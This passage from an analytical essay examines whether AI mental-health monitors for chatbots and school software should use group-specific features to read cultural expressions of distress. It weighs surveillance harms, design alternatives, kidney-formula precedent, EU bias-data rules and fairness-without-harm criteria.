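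It is more dangerous for a designer to write "Chinese users express depression through the body" into a language model's instructions, an alert or staff training than to use a numerical weight, which is not a generic statement and which most users will never see. Replacing the sentence with figures from an actual comparison would at least show the exceptions.

Critics who call such a sentence a stereotype still have to show what harm it does. Erin Beeghly, in *What Is a Stereotype? What Is Stereotyping?* (2015), argues against defining stereotypes as false or immoral, so the label alone doesn't make the sentence wrong.

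*AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) supports the claim that labels harm groups with the case of a Florida school district that shared grades and attendance records with the police, who used them to list "potential future criminals". The board ended the arrangement after 30 organizations campaigned against it. Ray and Boitey argue that such a list can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because officers treat a listed child differently, and the child comes to distrust them, withdraws from society and becomes more inclined to crime. This mechanism is plausible, but the Florida case doesn't measure it, and being suspected of criminality is more damaging than being suspected of sadness.

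### The wrong of not being understood

Omitting a group's own ways of speaking from a monitor can also wrong people. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes hermeneutical injustice, which people suffer when society's shared concepts don't let them understand or communicate an important part of their experience because their group has had little say in forming those concepts. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, so when she applied for unemployment benefits she cited "personal reasons" for leaving, and the authorities turned her down.

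The men in Dhaka who speak of "tension", by contrast, have a word that works well among themselves, but the monitor and the people who built it lack the concept. Gaile Pohlhaus extended Fricker's idea in 2012 to cases like this, in which a marginalized group has developed its own concepts and more powerful people refuse to learn them. Fricker had allowed that the difficulty can also lie in how people speak. An autistic user who says in a flat tone that they plan to die has all the words needed, but may still fail to get a suitable response.

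This counts against leaving a monitor as it is, but it doesn't necessarily support a group variable. Someone who learned what Carmita Wood meant would understand the next woman who described a similar experience without asking about her background. A group-specific feature can even repeat the injustice. Many men in Dhaka regard some "tension" as normal or useful. If a designer abroad decides that the word indicates illness whenever a Bangladeshi writes it, the monitor overrides what the speakers understand it to mean.

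### What school monitors have led to

In American schools, a flag can lead to a talk with a counsellor, a punishment or an arrest, and the moral arguments so far leave out these differences. According to Cai's *Beyond the Classroom* (2026), Gaggle, one of the largest monitoring companies, serves more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts. *Hand in hand* reports national surveys from the summer of 2025 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. In these surveys, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said that their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of parents said so.

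The reports on these systems document the burden that flags impose, though none describes a feature tied to culture. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, examined data from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 caused by homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district says it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts and that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

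Lurye also describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle detected it. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her speak to her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

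A mental health alert can also lead to a child being hospitalized by force. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalizations may have saved a child's life, but no published figures show how many of them involved a child in danger. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

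Older surveys suggest that schools use monitoring more often to discipline students than to help them. In 2022, 78% of teachers at monitored schools said the software had identified students for discipline, and 54% said it had connected students to a counsellor, therapist or social worker (Education Week, 2022). The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) found that 44% of teachers knew of police contact resulting from monitoring. The organization's 2025 report describes discipline, police contact and outing as still significant, but no more common than in 2023–24.

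Outing means revealing that someone is gay or transgender without their consent. In the 2022 survey, 13% of students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Among LGBTQ+ students it was 29%, according to an email from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Several students may have had the same person in mind, so these figures don't measure how many students were outed. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) explains that monitoring software often flags LGBTQ material as inappropriate or sexually explicit, and that more states are requiring schools to tell parents about a student's gender identity or sexuality. LGBTQ+ students are at higher risk of suicide, so a designer could have a good statistical case for a feature that recognizes them. But if an alert reached a hostile parent, that feature could put the student in more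 danger.

LAist reports that disabled students and LGBTQ students are also more likely to say that monitoring got them disciplined, sometimes for how they reacted to being flagged. Education Week (2023) found that special education teachers and teachers at schools receiving federal money for low-income students were more likely than others to know of a student whom the police had contacted after a flag. Hurkadli and Stewart cite research that schools monitor disabled students more, which would cause more flags even if the error rates were equal, so these findings don't show that monitors misread disabled students. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) likewise concludes that students who have only a school-issued device face more surveillance.

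The vendors could investigate error rates, but four leading companies did not know whether their software disproportionately targeted marginalized students, according to an email titled *Members of Congress Release New Report on Risks of Student Activity Monitoring*. Outsiders have struggled to get even basic information. Students in Lawrence sued their district over the surveillance in August 2025 and asked for records about its switch from Gaggle to another vendor. A federal judge ruled that the district broke state law by not producing them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. The ruling didn't address whether the monitoring was constitutional.

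The alerts themselves can be a hazard. According to Newsday, when reporters asked a district in Washington State what Gaggle had flagged, the district inadvertently gave them almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, unredacted and stored without a password. This exposure could have harmed a correctly flagged student as much as one flagged by mistake.

Against these harms, companies claim to have saved thousands of lives, but EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) reports that their evidence is internal data. GoGuardian, another large vendor, says that counties using its suicide-alert software have 26% lower youth suicide rates, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Counties that buy such software may also spend more on counsellors. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide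 Trends* accounts for some of these differences by comparing trends over time in 65 counties with the software and 1,236 without it. But county figures can't show whether an alert reached the young people who would otherwise have died.

### From an offer of help to a police visit

Under the threshold formula, a group-specific feature that is permissible when a flag brings an offer of help can become impermissible when it brings the police. In the table, the benefit of finding one at-risk person stays the same while the harm of a false alarm grows. The figures in the middle column are invented.

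| What a flag brings | False alarms worth accepting to find one at-risk person | Lowest risk that justifies a flag |
|---|---|---|
| A helpline number on the screen | 200 | 0.5% |
| A talk with a school counsellor | 50 | 2% |
| A police visit | 5 | 17% |
| A police visit to a family that fears deportation | 1 | 50% |

In the two-group example, about 4% of the people in group B whom the new feature flagged were at risk. That is high enough to justify giving them a helpline number or a talk with a counsellor, but far too low to justify a police visit. The feature, the users and the accuracy are the same in every row of the table. Police visits may also do less good than the table assumes, if students who fear them stop writing about how they feel.

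The last row creates a problem for the argument from equal protection. A designer who wants to protect an immigrant group may lower the threshold for flagging its members, but false alarms may also hurt those members most. Hurkadli and Stewart report that immigration officers have contacted students after monitoring software flagged them. In the 2025 survey, 17% of teachers said that their school shared student information such as grades and attendance with immigration enforcement, and 23% said that it recorded whether a student was undocumented. Using a student's country of origin to interpret distress would give schools another reason to keep such data.

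The response to a flag also affects how much weight each moral argument deserves. The student with bronchitis can ignore a helpline number, so in that case her complaint about being judged by her group is real but small. If an officer comes to her door and not to her classmate's, she bears a serious burden because of how other Chinese people supposedly talk. Even an accurate rule would send officers mainly to people who are not in danger, and would concentrate those visits in one group. The man who hides his origin has the most to lose from an officer's visit, and he may also lose something if a reviewer only reads the alert.

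A defender could reply that a death is so much worse than a frightening visit that even a low risk justifies sending the police. That would be a good reply if a visit were the only way to reach the person and usually prevented the death, but schools can often do something milder first. According to District Administration, the research organization RAND advises schools to limit their reliance on the police and to track false positives, discipline and police involvement after alerts.

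But designers often can't control the response. Of the 14 school surveillance companies that O'Daffer and Bloss identified, 12 said they monitored students around the clock and only six described a human review team. Two offered a crisis service whose staff could contact the police at their own discretion. In the 2022 survey, 37% of teachers at schools that monitored students outside school hours said that after-hours alerts went directly to the police. The same message could therefore go to a counsellor if a student wrote it in the afternoon, but to the police if the student wrote it at night. A designer who defends a group-specific feature by saying that it leads only to an offer of help would have to turn it off whenever the alerts go to the police.

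## Designs that attend to expression without sorting people by group

Several designs respond to how a person writes without using the person's background. They give designers an alternative to ignoring unfamiliar expressions of distress or labeling users by group and treating them differently. Researchers have mostly tested them in clinics and small phone studies, so it is uncertain how well they would work in a chatbot's monitor.

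### A precedent from kidney medicine

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. For about two decades, the recommended American formulas also included race. The 2009 version multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because studies had found higher average creatinine levels in Black Americans. Like the *c* term in a monitor, the multiplier moved every Black patient's result in the same direction. It made their kidneys look healthier, which could delay a diagnosis.

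In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared more than 20 approaches to estimating kidney function. It recommended a new formula without race and wider testing for cystatin C, another substance in the blood (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024, *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*). According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force wanted all American laboratories to adopt the 2021 formula immediately.

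*Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that the old formulas underestimate Black adults' kidney function even more if the race term is simply deleted, so the developers recalculated the other weights too. *CYSTATIN C* notes that the new formula still slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others. Adding cystatin C helps, because estimates based on it don't seem to depend on race. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that a formula using both creatinine and cystatin C comes closer to measured kidney function and has a smaller bias between racial groups. However, the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not widely available.

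The answer to a well-chosen question could make the group label less useful to a monitor, as cystatin C does for kidney doctors. But researchers can check each kidney formula against direct measurements of kidney function, while there is no comparable measurement of despair for checking a monitor's estimates.

### A second sign or a question before an alert

In the earlier example of two groups of 10,000 users, giving extra weight to bodily complaints newly flags 30 at-risk people in group B and 5 in group A, along with 693 people in each group who are not at risk. The designer could apply the extra weight to any user in either group who also shows another sign, such as having stopped eating. Alternatively, the chatbot could ask everyone newly flagged whether they are thinking about suicide, and alert a reviewer only if they say yes.

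Suppose that 60% of the newly flagged people who are at risk show the second sign, compared with 5% of the others, and that 70% and 1% would answer yes to the question. (These rates are invented.)

| Rule for bodily complaints | Extra people found, group A | Extra people found, group B | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight in group B only | 0 | 30 | 693 |
| Extra weight for everyone | 5 | 30 | 1,386 |
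| For everyone, with a second sign | 3 | 18 | 69 |
| For everyone, after a "yes" to the question | 4 | 21 | 14 |

Asking the question finds nearly as many people at risk as the group-specific rule and causes far fewer false alarms, but the question is intrusive, and the chatbot has to ask it of 1,386 people who are in no danger. Requiring a second sign bothers fewer people but misses more of those at risk. The monitor probably missed these people in the first place partly because they showed few other signs, so requiring a second sign may work less well in practice than in the table.

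*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) examines what five American teenagers typed on their phones before being hospitalized for suicidal crises. It shows why a second sign is needed and why software may not find it. Suicide-related language became more common before hospitalization in four of the teenagers, but it also appeared outside the crises, and the word list used to detect it couldn't distinguish a joke from a statement of intent. Two clinicians who read the messages noticed conflicts with other people and stress at school. The software that sorted messages by topic missed these, largely because it couldn't follow a conversation.

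A question has a different weakness: people may not answer it truthfully. Some of the autistic adults in Cassidy's survey had kept suicidal thoughts to themselves because they feared the consequences. If only 40% of the at-risk people in group B said yes, the question would identify 12 of them instead of 21, and much of the gap between the groups would remain.

The chatbot can therefore offer something mild, such as a helpline number, even to people who say no. Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, similarly used a graded response to protect their participants. Anyone who reported active suicidal thoughts in a survey saw a list of crisis resources, and the research team contacted those who reported severe ones. The grading relied on people's own answers, which are easier to grade than a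 monitor's guesses.

A milder response to uncertain cases can also hide a disparity from an auditor who only counts flags. If the monitor's assessments are more often uncertain for one group, members of that group may get a helpline number when they need help from a person.

### Asking what the problem means to the person

Psychiatrists already have a standard way to ask about unfamiliar expressions of distress. The Cultural Formulation Interview, published in the DSM-5 in 2013, is a set of 16 questions about how patients understand their problem, what they think caused it, how they have coped and what help they want. A clinician can ask a Bangladeshi man what he means by "tension" without relying on a theory about Bangladeshis. Haug and DeMarinis (2026) point out in *Efficacy testing of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* that the interview is meant for all patients, whatever their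 ethnicity.

*Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Svamo, DeMarinis and Haug, 2026) describes field trials with 318 patients in six countries, in which patients and clinicians generally found the interview feasible, acceptable and useful. The trials didn't test whether it leads to better diagnoses.

A randomized trial in Stockholm came closer. *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice from implementing the DSM-5 cultural formulation* (Wallin, Galanti and colleagues, 2022) compared the usual assessment of new psychiatric patients with and without the interview.

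| Diagnosed with depression | With the interview | Usual assessment | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 patients | 33.6% | 27.9% | 1.20 (0.83–1.75) |
| Native language not Swedish | 42.1% | 26.1% | 1.61 (0.91–2.86) |
| Native Swedish speakers | 28.6% | 32.4% | 0.88 (0.53–1.46) |

The pattern is consistent with the interview helping clinicians recognize depression in people who express it differently. But chance could explain all three differences, and the middle row depends on only 36 diagnoses. The trial also couldn't show whether the additional diagnoses were correct, and the interview didn't reduce the share of patients who had no definite diagnosis after the assessment.

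A later Swedish trial, with children, was even less conclusive. Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment* that they stopped early because, after 18 months, they had recruited only 57 of the 248 participants they needed. Children whose parents had the interview had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, but the researchers advise caution because the groups were small and they had limited information about the children before treatment.

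These trials provide little evidence about people in immediate danger. Wallin's team excluded patients at acute risk of suicide, and a review cited by Svamo and colleagues found that the interview may be harder to use with suicidal patients. The interview is also long. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* gives a typical duration of 20 minutes, but the six interviews in Haug and DeMarinis's study took between 17 and 68 minutes. Silvius, Antezana and Ghane (2024) found in *Symptom vs context* that clinicians at a large Dutch mental health provider used the interview in only 13.2% of intakes.

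A chatbot would reliably ask all 16 questions, but few users would answer that many. A designer could use only the opening ones, which ask people to describe the problem in their own words. The questions about cultural identity are the least promising. Some patients in Sweden found them abstract and hard to understand, especially if their Swedish was limited, and clinicians in the children's trial found them awkward to ask.

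### Comparing users with their own past

A monitor can also look for a change in how someone writes:

change = (today's rate − the user's usual rate) / the user's usual variation

Suppose one man usually mentions "tension" in 30% of his messages and another in 3%, and today both mention it in 30%. The first is writing as he always does, while the second has increased his use tenfold. Comparing each person with his own usual rate largely removes the effect of a group's habits, because those habits are already part of each member's rate. The same comparison would also protect an autistic user whose tone is always flat.

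Jacobucci and colleagues tested the value of a person's own history in 70 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviours. For 28 days, an app took a screenshot every five seconds while they used their phones, and they answered up to six short surveys a day about suicidal thoughts. Models used the screenshots from the two hours before each survey to predict whether the person would report suicidal thoughts.

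The best model had an AUC of 0.83 when it was trained on everyone's earlier surveys and tested on the same people's later ones. For people not in its training data, its AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. A much simpler model based on a list of 276 crisis terms reached 0.62 for new people.

However, the model achieved its 0.83 mostly by learning which participants often had suicidal thoughts, rather than by detecting changes within a person. When the researchers replaced each prediction with that person's average prediction, which removes all information about timing, the AUC rose to 0.86. The model's median AUC for telling an individual's worse moments from their better ones was 0.70, among the 39 people for whom the researchers could calculate it.

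Six participants reported suicidal thoughts in every survey of the test period. A monitor that looked only for changes might never flag them, because suicidal thoughts were usual for them. It would also have nothing to compare a new user with. One of the adolescents in Treves's study entered hospital ten days after joining. For the others, the researchers calculated a usual rate from the whole six-month study, including time after the hospitalization. A working monitor would have only data from the past.

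It is also unknown whether personal baselines narrow gaps between cultural groups. About 85% of Jacobucci's participants were White, and the researchers say they had too few people to compare groups. A baseline requires the company to keep a long record of someone's private messages. That record could harm the man who hides his origin more than a single inference about his origin would.

### Building phrase lists and data with communities

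People who use an expression can tell designers what it means, when it is harmless and what response they would accept. Cassidy's team, for example, rewrote a questionnaire with autistic adults, and its clearer answer options could help other respondents too.

Community members could supply phrases along with ordinary uses of the same words, such as the Dhaka men's remark that their brain "hangs". The designer could then train the monitor on both and apply it to everyone. The word list in Treves's study included teenage slang and emoji. In earlier research, it had detected suicide-related language with high sensitivity, although it also picked up jokes.

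Such lists must still be tested like any other phrase list, because community members can be wrong about how well a phrase predicts danger. They may also be unsure what a word signals, as Rickford's advisory panel was about "tension". A designer who consults only community leaders or clinicians may never learn the phrases teenagers use.

### What it costs to guess someone's group

A group-specific rule requires a group label for every user, and most operators would have to guess it. The classifier that Aguirre's team used to infer race from tweets was right 82% of the time. If a classifier is 82% accurate in each of the example's two groups of 10,000 people, it will misclassify 1,800 people in each group, and the monitor will apply the wrong rule to all 3,600.

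In group B, the rule would then find about 25 additional at-risk people instead of 30. In group A, it would find about one and cause 125 additional false alarms. In total, it would find about 26 people and cause 693 false alarms. Under the invented rates in the table, asking everyone the question found 25 people with 14 false alarms and didn't require the chatbot to guess anything.

Guessing users' groups works even less well for a small minority, because most of the people given the minority's special rule will belong to the majority. Aguirre's team avoided some errors by discarding users whose race the classifier was unsure about. An auditor can do that, but a monitor has to decide how to treat every user.

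### Labels for audits only, and what the law allows

An operator can use group labels to test a monitor without giving them to the monitor. Volunteers state their group for an audit, and the designer uses the results to improve the phrases, questions or training data for everyone. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) recommends collecting race for this purpose even if a model doesn't use it, and telling people so. An audit only reveals a gap, so a designer who can't close it with general changes must still choose between sorting people by group and accepting the gap.

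European law now supports this division. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in July 2026. It describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. The new EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lets companies process sensitive data, including ethnic origin and health, for that purpose when strictly necessary. They must meet six conditions:

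- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
- The company records why it needed them.

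The permission covers companies that develop or use AI systems, including systems the Act doesn't class as high-risk. It creates no duty to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but for many it starts only on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

A group-specific feature needs each user's label for as long as the monitor runs, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete, even if the company argues that the feature also "corrects" bias. The company would probably need another legal basis, such as the user's explicit consent. It could more easily use labels to balance its training data, as Reeves's team did, and then delete them. The ban on access by other parties may make independent audits harder, since an outside auditor would also need the labels.

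American law has no single equivalent. Beyond the constitutional limits that Hellman discusses, the rules depend on who runs the monitor and where. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act required health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. As issued, it did not ban the use of race. In California, operators will have to check for racial discrimination as part of their duties under Adam's Law, which will be difficult without some form of label.

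### When a separate model is defensible

Sometimes a single model serves one group at another's expense. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example in which the same features predict opposite outcomes in two groups. A separate model for each group is wrong 33% of the time. A single model fits the slightly larger group, so it is wrong for 33% of that group and 67% of the other. Forcing it to be equally accurate for both makes it wrong for 50% of each, which is fair in one sense but leaves both groups worse off than separate models would.

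Ustun and colleagues propose that separate models are acceptable if they meet two conditions. Each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as a single model that ignores groups, and at least as accurate as any other group's model. If *R* is a model's error rate for group *g* on new cases, then

*R*(own model) ≤ *R*(single model) and *R*(own model) ≤ *R*(any other group's model)

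They call these conditions rationality and envy-freeness. People who care only about accuracy would then have a reason to state their group truthfully. But the conditions protect each group as a whole, so the woman from Toronto could still do worse under a "Chinese" model that helped most other people in her group.

Developers often fail to meet these conditions. Suriyakumar and colleagues examined six clinical datasets, grouping people by traits such as age, sex and HIV status. They used error rate to test the standard method, a logistic regression with group variables, and found that at least one condition failed for at least one group in four of the six datasets. In a model for sleep apnea, adding group information reduced overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60.

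They then tested race in a model that predicts death among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex made predictions significantly worse for Black men and for men in the "other" racial category. But a separate model for Black women cut their error rate by about 33 percentage points compared with a model that ignored race and sex. No method worked for every group, so the researchers recommend also training a model without group information and comparing the two models for each group.

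Later research supports testing each case. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found that separate models did well when the groups were balanced, but failed to beat a single model for age or gender groups on the Ham10000 dataset. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) avoids sensitive labels by having the software form its own groups and train a model for each, so that every group prefers its own model. It reportedly outperformed methods that used them. A monitor built this way might group people by how they write, but those groups could still closely match ethnicity, and only an audit would reveal it.

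A comparison of monitors has to weigh missed at-risk users against false alarms, as the threshold formula does. Overall accuracy is the wrong test because, if 0.15% of users are at risk, a monitor that never flags anyone is right 99.85% of the time.

Per 100,000 records of Black patients, Reeves's separate suicide model found about 12 more suicide records than the single model that ignored race when choosing its training records. But it also raised about 27,000 more false alarms, or roughly 2,200 for each additional suicide record it found, which could be justified only if the response to an alarm were mild. The single model trained on balanced data found almost as many suicide records as the separate model, with far fewer false alarms.

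If a separate model passes this test, an operator could offer it to users who want the monitor to take their background into account and use the general model for everyone else. Some people would decline even if the separate model were more accurate for them, because they don't want a company to know their background.
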